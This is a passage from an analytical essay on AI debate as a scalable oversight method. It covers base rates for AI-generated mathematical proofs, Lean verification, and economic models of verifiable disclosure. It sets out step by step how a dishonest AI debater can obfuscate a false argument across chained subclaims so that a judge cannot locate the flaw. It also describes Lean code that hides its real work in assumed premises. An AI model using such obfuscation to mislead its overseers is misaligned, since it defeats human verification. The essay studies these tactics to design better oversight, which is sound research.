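One team did count its failures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, cut the 700 answers to 212 that seemed potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded those, marking 12 as ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended, and giving a definite verdict on the other 200.

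Of those 200 answers, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, although the AI verifier had accepted them. The other 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but 50 of these solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Only 13 (6.5%) were correct in a meaningful sense. So the base rate depends on what the judge counts as success, even when the reference class is fixed. A debate judge could easily face the same problem, because a debater can give a flawless argument for a convenient reading of the question.

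The grading was a little uncertain. Five mathematicians examined Aletheia's original answer to one problem, and four accepted it. The fifth objected that a key step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without enough rigour, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team also kept finding that supposedly new solutions already existed, which reduced its count of novel ones from nine at one point to four. In the other nine of the 13 cases, a solution was already in the literature.

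Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The right expert could easily have found most of the answers that held up, so the rate is weak evidence of how often Aletheia would be right on a problem that had defeated experts.

By October the figures were very different. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's results. Even if every other proof in the release was wrong, the share of correct results would be higher than the 31.5% in the Erdős study. The problems were also much harder. DeepMind's experts judged that none of Aletheia's four novel solutions amounted to a research paper by itself, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the Erdős results of January 2026, which came from an OpenAI model, as low-hanging fruit. Leech and colleagues count at least three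 of the October results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

Some of the rise surely comes from selection rather than progress. A different company built the model, chose the problems and decided what to publish, while DeepMind reported every answer its mathematicians graded. Still, a judge that took its rate from the Erdős study in February and required better than even odds would have rejected all 722 manuscripts in October, including hundreds with machine-checked proofs. Unlike Aaronson's record for P versus NP, a rate for AI-written proofs may be badly wrong within a year, and debaters in training could change much faster than that.

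### Declining to read a proof that may be right

Mathematicians had anticipated part of this in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its first concern is that AI can produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs and put growing pressure on peer review. In terms of the calculation, the group feared that the detection probability was falling. Old signs of a bad proof, such as Aaronson's, help less when a wrong proof looks professional.

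The October release raised the opposite problem, a proof that looked bad but may well have been right. It concerned the Partition Principle, the statement in set theory that a set cannot be split into more parts than it has elements. The principle follows from the axiom of choice, and for over a century nobody knew whether the axiom also follows from the principle. OpenAI's paper gives a proof that it does not, with Lean code. The set theorist Asaf Karagila, who had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution, describes his reaction in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026). He skimmed the paper and found it muddled and strangely organised. He also noticed that it cited unpublished lecture notes, some of them his own. He can usually tell from a skim what the author of a paper on the axiom of choice was trying to do, but this time he could not. He decided not to send the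 whisky or spend time on the proof.

Karagila's refusal resembles a mathematician's dismissal of a stranger's letter, but his reasons were different. He complained that the burden of making a paper readable falls on its author, and that he had his own research and doctoral students to attend to. He compared the release to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a computer with requests until it can do nothing else. He did not name a mathematical error or argue that proofs of this kind are usually wrong.

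Declining to read an argument and refusing to credit it are separate decisions. A mathematician can leave a proof unread and have no opinion about it, but a debate judge has to name a winner. If the judge treats bad writing as evidence of error, it may be relying on a pattern seen in human authors. An experienced set theorist who writes a muddled paper is perhaps likely to be muddled about the proof too. That connection may be much weaker for a model that can produce machine-checked mathematics and still explain it badly.

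If many experts make Karagila's choice, the base rate also becomes harder to learn. On November 14, he reported in *Blog posts from 2026* that most of the people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read OpenAI's papers. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that unexamined manuscripts will arrive faster than people can separate the good proofs from the bad ones. Lipton had earlier defended reading even amateur proofs about P versus NP. He and DeMillo think mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that posting a file does not start that process. Without that process, the papers will pile up with no verdicts from which to calculate a base rate.

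### Letting a computer check instead

An obvious objection is that a computer-checked proof needs no base rate. Karagila heard a version of this objection after he said that he had not read the Lean code and did not intend to. Some readers took his refusal as a reason to disregard everything else he had written.

The calculation supports these readers. Suppose a formal checker would let through one in every 10,000 flawed proofs. A stranger's proof of a famous conjecture, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, would then be about 91% likely to be sound if it passed. If the checker let through one in a million, the figure would be 99.9%. With a detection probability this high, the judge can reach the right verdict even if it has a poor estimate of the base rate and does not understand the proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman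 says he believes results that Lean has verified, though he calls this basically an appeal to authority. An authority that reliable would be very useful to a weak judge.

The judge still has to check that the code proves the claim in dispute. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a computer-checked proof may not match the written one. Formal checking is also not available for everything. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits what a model can build on. Even stating a problem can take a lot of work. Xena describes an attempt to write the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean that needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library. No one knows how to write the premises of an argument about icebergs, or about whether a company's plan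 is safe, in such a language.

The checked proofs are a biased sample for estimating how many of the unchecked ones are sound. If OpenAI found a flaw while formalizing a paper, it could repair the proof or leave it out, so the published papers with complete Lean proofs would be correct almost automatically. The papers without code did not go through that filter, which may be why all three withdrawals were among them.

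A better estimate would come from drawing perhaps 50 of the unformalized manuscripts at random, trying to formalize each one, and recording every error. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more formalizations as it obtains them, but if it reports only the successful ones, the bias will remain. Some attempts would fail because Lean lacks the necessary definitions, and those failures couldn't be counted as errors. If 10 of the 50 papers ended that way and the other 40 were all correct, the share of correct papers in the sample could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. A judge would most need a base rate for papers like those 10.

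## Setting the rule when a debater chooses how complex to be

Even an accurate base rate describes how debaters argued before they knew how the judge would use it. Strangers who send proofs to a mathematician rarely tailor them to the way the mathematician screens proofs, but training pushes a debater towards whatever has won before. If the judge credits long arguments that nobody refutes, dishonest debaters have a reason to write long arguments, and the share of long arguments that are sound falls. How far it falls depends on how easily a dishonest debater can write a long, unsound argument that nobody refutes.

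### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano describe a strategy that works even if the debater doesn't know how to make its lie convincing. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer it has to defend is right, and about 50% likely if that answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to help support the answer if someone wrongly accepts it. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts the subclaim and that it implies the answer, then defends both assertions in the same way. After many rounds, it either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily reach a false conclusion.

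Suppose both debaters know that a bridge will collapse under a certain load, but the dishonest one must argue that it will hold. This debater asserts that the steel meets its rated strength and that, if it does, the bridge will hold. At least one of these assertions must be false, but an opponent who has not tested the steel cannot tell which.

A second round shows how the flaw gets harder to find. Call the false conclusion F and the claim about the steel A, so that the debater has asserted "A" and "if A, then F". To defend A, it picks another statement B with even odds and asserts "if B, then A" and "A or B". These do prove A, because the first gives A when B is true and the second gives A when B is false. (Barnes and Christiano write "A or B" in a longer but logically equivalent form.) To defend "if A, then F", the debater picks a statement C and does the same thing again. It now has four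 assertions, and which of them is false depends on A, B and C:

| A | The other statement | The one false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | A or B |
| True | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| True | C is false | C, or (if A, then F) |

In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if A is false, "if A, then F" is true and so are both assertions that defend it, and the flaw must be in the defence of A. If A is true, both assertions that defend A are true, and the flaw must be in the defence of "if A, then F". When A, B and C are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, each of the four assertions has a one in four chance of being the false one.

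The recipe works only if the opponent is as ignorant as the debater. Suppose the debate lasts ten rounds, and the opponent has to pick the right half each time, guessing whenever it doesn't know. An opponent that knows none of the chosen statements finds the flaw about 0.1% of the time, one that knows half of them about 6%, and one that knows nine in ten about 60%. The detection probability therefore depends on whether the dishonest debater can find enough statements that its opponent can't settle. If the two debaters are copies of one model, the dishonest one can choose statements that it can't settle itself.

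### The base rate moves when the judge uses it

A small model with 100 arguments shows what happens when dishonest debaters can choose this tactic. Fifty of the arguments are honest and sound. Ten of those have to be complex because no short argument exists for their conclusions, and the other 40 are simple. The remaining 50 arguments are dishonest and can be either simple or complex. The judge credits an unrefuted argument if it is more likely than not to be sound.

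Suppose only five of the dishonest arguments are complex at first. Ten of the 15 complex arguments are sound, so the base rate is 67% and the judge accepts them all. Dishonest debaters learn that complex arguments win, and soon all 50 use them. Now only ten of 60 complex arguments are sound, so the base rate is 17% and the judge rejects them all. Dishonest debaters can no longer win with complex arguments, so they return to simple ones. Only the ten honest complex arguments remain, so the judge has good reason to start accepting complex arguments again.

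If the judge keeps following the base rate, neither always accepting complex arguments nor always rejecting them can last. A researcher would accurately measure a base rate of 67% among the arguments in the first stage and 17% among those in the second, but either figure would mislead a judge who relied on it in the next stage.

There is a stable outcome between these extremes, in which neither the judge nor the dishonest debaters can gain by changing what they do. To find it, suppose that attacks expose the flaw in 95% of simple lies and 2% of complex ones, and that nobody refutes a sound argument. The judge has no preference between accepting and rejecting complex arguments only if half of the survivors are sound. If x of the dishonest arguments are complex, 0.98x of them survive alongside the ten honest ones, so:

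0.98x = 10, which gives x ≈ 10.2

The dishonest debaters must also do equally well with either kind of lie. A simple lie wins when the attack misses its flaw, which happens 5% of the time. A complex lie wins when the attack misses and the judge also accepts the argument. If the judge accepts unrefuted complex arguments with probability a, then:

0.98a = 0.05, which gives a ≈ 5.1%

So about ten of the 50 lies are complex, and the judge accepts roughly one in 20 of the surviving complex arguments at random. It can't tell the honest ones from the lies, so it accepts both at the same rate. A sound but complex argument therefore wins about as rarely as a simple lie escapes detection. A debater would do almost as well with a bad simple argument for the same true answer, so training would barely reward it for giving the sound one.

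Making the judge more cautious does not change this acceptance rate. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the judge requires a 90% chance that an argument is sound, and only about one dishonest argument can be complex in the stable outcome. But the judge still accepts just 5.1% of unrefuted complex arguments, because a higher rate would lead dishonest debaters to make complex arguments again. Its records would then show that 90% of these arguments were sound, even though it rejected 95% of them. Someone who saw only the records might think the judge was making a basic mistake.

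Better checking of complex arguments helps slowly at first and then suddenly. The following figures keep detection at 95% for simple lies and return to the judge with a 50% threshold:

| Detection of complex lies | Complex lies, of 50 | Unrefuted complex arguments accepted | Lies that win, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 40 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 85% | 50 | 100% | 7.5 |

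As detection improves from 2% to 75%, more of the lies become complex because the judge can accept complex arguments more often. Above 80%, the judge can accept every unrefuted complex argument even if every lie is complex, because most of those arguments are still sound. More lies win than before, but all ten honest complex arguments also win, and the total number of mistakes falls from 10.5 to 7.5. A research team that raised detection from 2% to 50% and then counted complex lies might wrongly conclude that its checks had backfired.

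*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models a different setting, in which a persuader decides how much information to make public before the audience decides whether to verify anything. Here too, easier verification can have unexpected effects. It sometimes leads the persuader to reveal less, and the audience can end up worse off. The paper concludes that counting how often people check is not enough to evaluate a method of verification.

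### Committing to reject every complex argument

A judge could announce in advance that it will reject all unchecked complex arguments, whatever the base rate turns out to be. Dishonest debaters then gain nothing from complexity, so all 50 tell simple lies, of which an average of 2.5 escape detection. The judge also rejects the ten honest complex arguments, for a total of 12.5 mistakes per 100 arguments, compared with 12.0 in the stable outcome. In this model, the commitment prevents no false acceptances, and it makes the judge reject an average of 0.5 more honest complex arguments per 100 arguments.

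A fixed rule gives the judge predictability because it prevents cycling between accepting nearly everything and rejecting nearly everything. If the judge and debaters keep adapting to each other instead, the judge may go on cycling this way and never settle at one acceptance in 20, and many lies could win during the accepting phases.

But once dishonest debaters have stopped making complex arguments, every complex argument the judge sees is sound, and the judge has to reject it anyway. If it starts making exceptions, dishonest debaters will go back to using complexity. A human judge might find this rule hard to keep, whereas developers can leave a model's rule unchanged for the whole of training. They would have to forgo the obvious improvement of retraining the judge on debates with known answers, because that would teach it that complex arguments are always right.

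*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) offers a better reason to commit. In its model, a sender who wants to persuade a receiver decides what to investigate before reporting. The receiver learns the whole truth by committing to check only claims that the evidence is conclusively favourable. Only proof will then persuade the receiver, so the sender investigates as thoroughly as possible. A judge who credits only what it can verify might similarly push honest debaters to look harder for short arguments. If they found a short argument for one of the ten difficult conclusions, the judge's mistakes would fall from 12.5 to 11.5.

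However, a judge who accepts 5% of unrefuted complex arguments gives debaters nearly the same incentive to simplify, because a sound simple argument always wins in the model. Incentives also can't produce a simple argument when none exists. The strict rule therefore seems to work best when debaters could simplify but don't, and worst on the difficult questions that debate was proposed for.

### What the 100-argument model assumes

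The model's most important assumption is that any dishonest debater can freely write a complex argument. If only nine of the 50 could, the judge could accept every unrefuted complex argument, and at least half of those it accepted would still be sound. The outcome therefore depends on how many debaters could obfuscate compared with how many honest ones need a complex argument. The number who obfuscate today is weak evidence of how many could. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates suggest that many might be able to, but they cover only a few questions.

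The number of dishonest arguments is also fixed, as it would be if researchers assigned the sides. A system that picks its own answer might stop lying on questions with simple honest arguments, because those arguments always win, but it would have much less reason to stop on the hard questions.

The model also assumes that the judge can see which arguments are complex. In practice, a debater might make a long argument look short by citing a result whose proof contains all the difficulty. Finally, the model assumes that everyone knows the detection probabilities and responds to them perfectly. Trained debaters do not, and only experiments can show which of the judge's habits they learn to exploit.

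### Sceptical buyers, busy employers and complicated reports

Economists have studied similar problems since the 1980s. Much of this work starts from a seller who can prove how good a product is but may choose not to. A sensible buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out. The seller of the best product therefore reveals its quality, the seller of the second best does the same so that buyers don't mistake it for a worse product, and so on until nearly every seller has disclosed. Montero and Sheth (2019) explain in *Naivety about hidden information* that this result, called unravelling, requires buyers to be extremely sceptical about missing information. Earlier experiments had found that people are not sceptical enough.

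Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision maker may not need competition between the parties supplying information if the decision maker thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want. If the decision maker is naive or badly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for some of these weaknesses when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This seems encouraging for debate, where one side wins only if the other loses.

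These results, however, concern verifiable information. Suspicion of a silent seller works because a seller with a good product can show that it is good. An honest debater with a complex argument has already disclosed every step, and the judge still can't tell whether the steps are right, so scepticism can't prompt the debater to reveal anything more. When the judge is accepting complex arguments, honest debaters may also have little reason to help the judge tell them apart. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that, similarly, high-quality sellers may not mind being grouped with some lower-quality ones as long as the buyer still buys.

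*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a problem closer to that of a debate judge with limited time. A speaker wants a listener to grant a request, and whether the listener should grant it depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. For example, an employer wants to hire a worker who did well in both previous jobs, but has time to interview only one of the former employers.

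Suppose one applicant did well in both jobs, another did well only in the first, and a third did well only in the second. If the employer would hire the first applicant after checking one job, one of the other two can tell the same story and pass the same check. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under any rule, the probabilities of a mistake about these three applicants add up to at least one. They also prove that the employer needs only a fair coin to do as well as possible. Depending on the applicant's story, the coin may decide which job to check or whether to check at all. With the best rule, the overall chance of a mistake is never more than one in three.

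That limit depends on there being only two facts. Suppose a request depends on 1,000 facts, half of all requests are justified, and each unjustified request fails on exactly one fact, which is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. By the same reasoning, a listener who can check one fact will make a mistake at least 49.95% of the time. Rejecting every request would be wrong 50% of the time, so checking one fact barely helps.

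Glazer and Rubinstein's listener has no opponent to point out the bad fact. A debate judge does have an opponent to rely on, but when an argument is obfuscated, the opponent can't point out the flaw either. The judge's position is then close to the case with 1,000 facts.

They also ask whether the listener would keep to the best rule after hearing the speaker or would have to commit to it beforehand. They show that commitment is unnecessary, because the speaker has a best strategy that leaves the listener no reason to depart from the rule. The same is true in the 100-argument model. A judge who commits in advance to accepting 5.1% of unrefuted complex arguments makes 12.0 mistakes, the same number as in the stable outcome, and no other fixed acceptance rate produces fewer.

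*Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) studies a sender who can make the facts harder to check, which the speaker in Glazer and Rubinstein's model can't do. The sender knows whether a product is good or bad and chooses how complex to make a report about it. A certifier sees how complex the report is, decides how much effort to spend understanding it, and then approves or rejects the product. The paper assumes that senders with bad products can always imitate those with good ones, so both choose the same complexity and the certifier learns nothing from the choice.

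The result depends on what the certifier would do without reading the report. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If 80% of products are good, she would approve everything unread, and reading mainly gives her reasons to reject. A sender with a good product may then gain by making the report harder to understand, because the certifier will approve it on weaker evidence. If only 20% of products are good, she would reject everything unread. Complexity then hurts a sender with a good product, because the certifier understands less and also demands stronger evidence before approving. Perez-Richet and Prady prove that reports become simpler than they would naturally be when the certifier would reject without reading, and that they can become more complex when she would approve without reading.

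A certifier would reject everything without reading it when the base rate is below her threshold, which is also when a debate judge would use base-rate rejection. The paper therefore gives some support to the policy, since a judge inclined to reject should get simpler arguments. Its assumption about imitation also fits debate well, because honest and obfuscated arguments can look the same to a judge.

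Two other assumptions fit debate less well. First, all good products in the paper have the same natural complexity, and a good sender can simplify at a cost. This describes the 40 honest arguments in the model that can be short much better than the ten that can't. Second, Perez-Richet and Prady assume that when several outcomes are possible, the one good senders prefer will occur, because bad senders must copy them to avoid standing out. Training might not let honest debaters lead in this way.

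All these decision makers reason correctly, but real judges may not. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin report a laboratory experiment in which senders had to tell the truth but could choose how complex to make their reports. The senders chose complex reports more than half the time. This helped them because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing complex reports, perhaps because they were overconfident or didn't suspect the senders' motives. If a debate judge made similar mistakes, complex lies would win more often than the model predicts.

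### Signs that a dishonest debater can copy

The judge would not have to reject honest complex arguments along with the lies if something visible distinguished them, but complexity alone doesn't. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, report that company managers use complex disclosures sometimes to obscure and sometimes to inform. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2021), in *The Good, the Bad and the Complex*, show that even the designer of a good product may choose to make it complex.

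A more specific sign helps only if most dishonest debaters can't imitate it. Suppose eight of the ten honest complex arguments in the model have some sign of quality, such as careful citations. If at most eight of the 50 dishonest debaters could ever produce the sign, the judge can accept every unrefuted argument that has it. If all 50 could produce it, the sign is useless in the long run, even if none has tried yet. A study of untrained debaters might still find that it predicts soundness perfectly. The recipe already includes this kind of imitation, since it has the debater choose subclaims an honest debater would make.

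Mathematics had a clear case of copied signs in 2026. On August 30, AIX Global Innovations posted a 54-page paper claiming to have solved all six Millennium Prize Problems then listed as unsolved, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The company said the work used $59,904 of time on IBM's quantum computers. Two days later it released code in Lean and said that anyone could use it to verify the results. In June, it had promoted an earlier claim with a press release describing a "proof trail" of more than 45,000 executed circuits.

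Ivezic (2026), in *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems*, examined the code and found no solution to any of the six. Four of the six results had the form "if these premises hold, then the theorem follows". Lean had checked the step from the premises to the conclusion, but the premises contained all the difficult mathematics, and the company attributed them to a proprietary system. For the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, the code only stated what somebody would have to prove. For the Hodge conjecture, it proved a piece of arithmetic about two short lists of numbers.

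The first four results have the same structure as the recipe's first step. The company asserted A and "if A, then F", and invited everyone to check the second assertion. It could also truthfully say that Lean's report on the axioms used was clean, but that report doesn't list premises written into the theorem itself. Ivezic mentions a similar failure from June 2026, when someone advertised a Lean proof that P equals NP. The first version of the code defined the statement to be proved as "True".

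The flaw in AIX's argument was much easier to find than one in an obfuscated argument. A script in the package listed the premises, so an expert could find the gap without solving any of the problems. Any debater can include Lean code, but a dishonest one can't produce a complete proof of the right statement, with no added premises, for a false claim unless the checker has a bug.

A judge who dismissed AIX's claim because of the kind of claim it was would soon have made a serious mistake by dismissing OpenAI's for the same reason. On September 8, nine days after AIX posted its paper, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents had found that solutions to the equations can sometimes "blow up". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed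 by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began only on September 1 and cost millions of dollars. Both companies said that machines had quickly solved a problem worth a million-dollar prize, and before September a judge would have found no true claims of that kind in the record.

An honest debater may notice something suspicious that the judge can't see. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's work suggested that the honest debater could then start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the debater's reasons for suspicion might rest on experience that a lay judge can't inspect.

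A more promising sign would be one a debater can show only if it knows which of its subclaims are true. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a way to test for this. In the RSA-2048 example, the opponent can't tell which claim is false, but it can secretly pick two primes and multiply them. It can then ask a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the debate the same questions about the new number. The opponent knows where the new number's factors are, so it can expose the copy if it claims there are none. If the copy admits it doesn't know, the original probably didn't know either.

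This works only if the opponent can make questions whose answers it secretly knows and the debater can't tell them from the real ones. That is impossible for some problems, such as certain puzzles built from cryptographic functions, which are so hard that nobody can efficiently make even one solved example. A reader also pointed out that the copy could always say "I don't know". That answer counts against the debater only if the test question is about as hard as the original, and the researchers didn't know how to define similar difficulty precisely. In the iceberg debate, the opponent would have to invent new physics claims that looked just like the disputed ones and know for certain whether they were true.

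## Counting the true arguments the rule would reject

If a judge can't tell honest complex arguments from obfuscated ones and rejects every argument it hasn't checked, it will reject some true ones. The 100-argument model assumed that ten of its 50 honest arguments had to be complex. Nobody has measured the real share, but there is good reason to expect it to be large on hard questions.

### Why a true answer can need a long argument

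Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer much more often than they can write an argument, in a reasonable time, that would make a layperson equally confident. Experts have concepts that keep their reasoning short, but a debater has to explain each concept to a lay judge. Trust that comes from experience is especially hard to justify to the judge, because there may be no short argument for it from simpler principles.

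*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar problem for AI systems. A model may have learned shortcuts that answer a question in a few steps, while an argument for the same answer that people could check might be about as long as the model's training data set.

The physics debates show how quickly honest arguments grow. Debaters wrote them as trees, with the answer at the top and each claim resting on the subclaims below it. Two honest trees were still unfinished at about 30 claims each. The one about icebergs had reached the end of only one branch. In the other, the debaters' largest disagreement at the end of any branch was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely.

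A judge must be very confident to settle such a disagreement in the honest debater's favour. Barnes and Christiano scored the debaters' probabilities with a rule that rewards accuracy. Under a logarithmic rule of this kind, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the judge must be about 98.9% sure of the claim before the honest debater scores higher. If the dishonest debater says 99% instead, the judge must be about 99.6% sure. These figures are close to the 99% confidence that judges often needed in the physics debates, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

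### How small doubts multiply

A judge who is 99% sure of every step may still have good reason to doubt the whole argument. If an argument needs all 30 of its steps to hold, and their errors are independent, the chance that it is sound is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 96% per step, the chance is 29%. The trees were less than half complete, so the full arguments may have had 60 steps or more.

| Confidence in each step | Chance that 30 steps all hold | Chance that 60 steps all hold | Longest argument accepted at a 50% threshold | Longest argument accepted at a 90% threshold |
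|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% | 692 steps | 105 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 55% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 96% | 29% | 9% | 16 steps | 2 steps |

Suppose a judge's 99% confidence in each step is accurate, and it sees 100 arguments of 30 steps. About 74 of them are sound, but if its threshold is 90%, it rejects all 100 because its confidence in each whole argument is only about 74%. If the threshold is 50%, a dishonest debater can still get an argument rejected without refuting any step, by lowering the judge's confidence in each one from 99% to 96%.

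Multiplying is correct only if the steps fail independently. If all 30 steps rely on the same measurement and the judge doubts nothing else, the whole argument is 99% likely to be sound. A judge that doesn't know how its doubts are related can conclude only that the probability is between 70% and 99%.

Dependence can also make multiplication greatly overestimate an argument's chance of being sound. In the obfuscated argument with one false assertion among 1,024, each assertion is 99.9% likely to be true, and multiplying gives the argument a 37% chance of being sound when its real chance is zero. A judge who multiplied would therefore trust this argument more than an honest one with 30 steps that are each 96% likely to be true.

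Barnes and Christiano tried to handle such cases by making later probabilities conditional on earlier answers. If A and B can't both be true, the honest debater can say that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true. This lets the honest debater express what it knows, but a dishonest debater can say the same about two steps of a sound argument, so the judge still has to decide whom to believe.

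Separate lines of evidence can keep a long argument from becoming unlikely to be sound. Suppose an honest debater arranges 30 steps as three independent arguments of ten steps, each enough by itself to establish the conclusion. If each step is 96% likely to be correct, each argument is 66% likely to be sound, and the chance that at least one is sound is 96%, compared with 29% for a single chain of 30 steps.

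*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol around this difference. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If a proposer says that 66 of 99 papers do, at least 17 of those 66 must be incorrect or unsupportive for the claim to be false. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random therefore has about a one in four chance of exposing a false claim. If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn it, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, a proposer whose argument is this sensitive loses immediately. This is a strict way of requiring stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't change the conclusion much.

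Some true claims can't meet this requirement however the debater arranges them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) mentions laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A claim that a long contract contains no such mistake is true only if every passage is right. Papers that seem to be separate evidence may also share a data set or a faulty method, and then they can all be wrong for the same reason.

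### What writing everything out would cost

The original hope was that debaters would never have to write out a large argument in full. Suppose White claims to have a forced win in a board game, and Black will have 30 possible moves at each of its next ten turns. A complete proof has to cover about 590 trillion lines of play, but in a debate Black chooses one move at a time and the judge sees only one line. As with the prime count, this approach covers every problem solvable with modest memory (the class PSPACE) if the debaters are all-powerful. However, a real debater playing Black may not know which move refutes a false claim.

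Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only answers to problems in a class called MA. The class is named for Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it. A problem is in MA if every true "yes" has a proof of manageable length that a fast checker, using some random choices, accepts more than two-thirds of the time. If the "yes" is false, the checker must accept any supposed proof less than a third of the time. Repeating the check makes mistakes rare. Computer scientists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE. The claim that White has a forced win would fall outside MA unless someone found a proof much shorter than the full list of lines.

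This limit comes from the difficulty of having debaters who can write out a whole computation and find a bad step in it, not from the judge's reading time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a dispute about a computation with a million simple logical steps by reading about 23 bits. The proposer writes down the result of every step, and the critic points to one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step it is and three more to check it.

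Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, accepts the loss of some true arguments. The proposer writes out every step in a form that people could judge, the critic points to one, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater does little more work than it would to solve the problem without a debate, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Obfuscation no longer helps a dishonest proposer, because the critic can go through the steps, predicting how people would judge each, until it finds the bad one.

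For example, a proposer reviewing research on caffeine and learning might leave out a study and predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, researchers ask human raters whether they see a clear flaw. The proposer wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters.

This works only when the complete argument is short enough to write. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 more to explain to a person, the full argument has about a million steps. Explaining only the step that the critic disputes would cut this to about 2,000, but the critic may again not know which step to dispute. Li and colleagues consider writing out the full tree infeasible in most cases.

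They also prove that better rules can't avoid this problem as long as debaters and judges can only ask for human verdicts, not inspect how people reach them. Consider a three-level argument in which every claim needs all ten of the claims below it, with 1,000 separate claims at the bottom. Any method that gives the right answer at least 95% of the time has to check at least 900 of those claims in the worst case, counting checks by the judge and an honest critic together. If they can't check that many, the judge has to either risk trusting false arguments of this shape or reject true ones.

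### A correct proof that mathematicians rejected

In a well-documented case, mathematicians wrongly rejected a proof that Kurt Heegner published in 1952. It concerned the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the ordinary fractions. In some of these systems, whole numbers still factor into primes in only one way. Mathematicians knew of nine such systems, and by 1934 they had proved that there was at most one more. Heegner's proof ruled out a tenth. According to Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, Heegner never held a university post.

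Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, describes the style of Heegner's paper as amateurish and rather mystical. The paper relied on an old textbook by Heinrich Weber, and by 1952 nobody knew that book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. Mathematicians thought his proof had a gap. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, reports that participants at a 1963 conference reaffirmed the view that the proof was wrong. People commonly said that it depended on an unproved conjecture of Weber's, but Stark calls this "absolutely false" because Heegner used the conjecture only in other parts of the paper.

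Heegner died in 1965. Soon afterwards, Stark and Alan Baker each published a proof of the same result, and several mathematicians went back to Heegner's. Birch had also heard that it was wrong, but after studying Weber he was satisfied by the end of 1967 that it was right, if too brief. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem because of the later proofs, about 15 years late. Heegner's paper also contained the beginnings of a method that nobody had noticed, and Heegner points, as they are now called, became an important tool in number theory.

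This wasn't a pure case of base-rate rejection, since people did name an error, though the wrong one. A single case also can't show how often such mistakes happen. Still, a sensible filter would reject an outsider's odd paper built on a forgotten book, and the people who corrected the mistake were free to work on the problem for years. When a judge rejects an argument during training, normally nobody rereads it, and the debater becomes less likely to produce another one like it.

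### Who wins after a rejection

A judge that refuses to credit an argument still has to decide how to score the debate. It could award the win to the opponent, give neither side any reward, or refer the argument for closer study.

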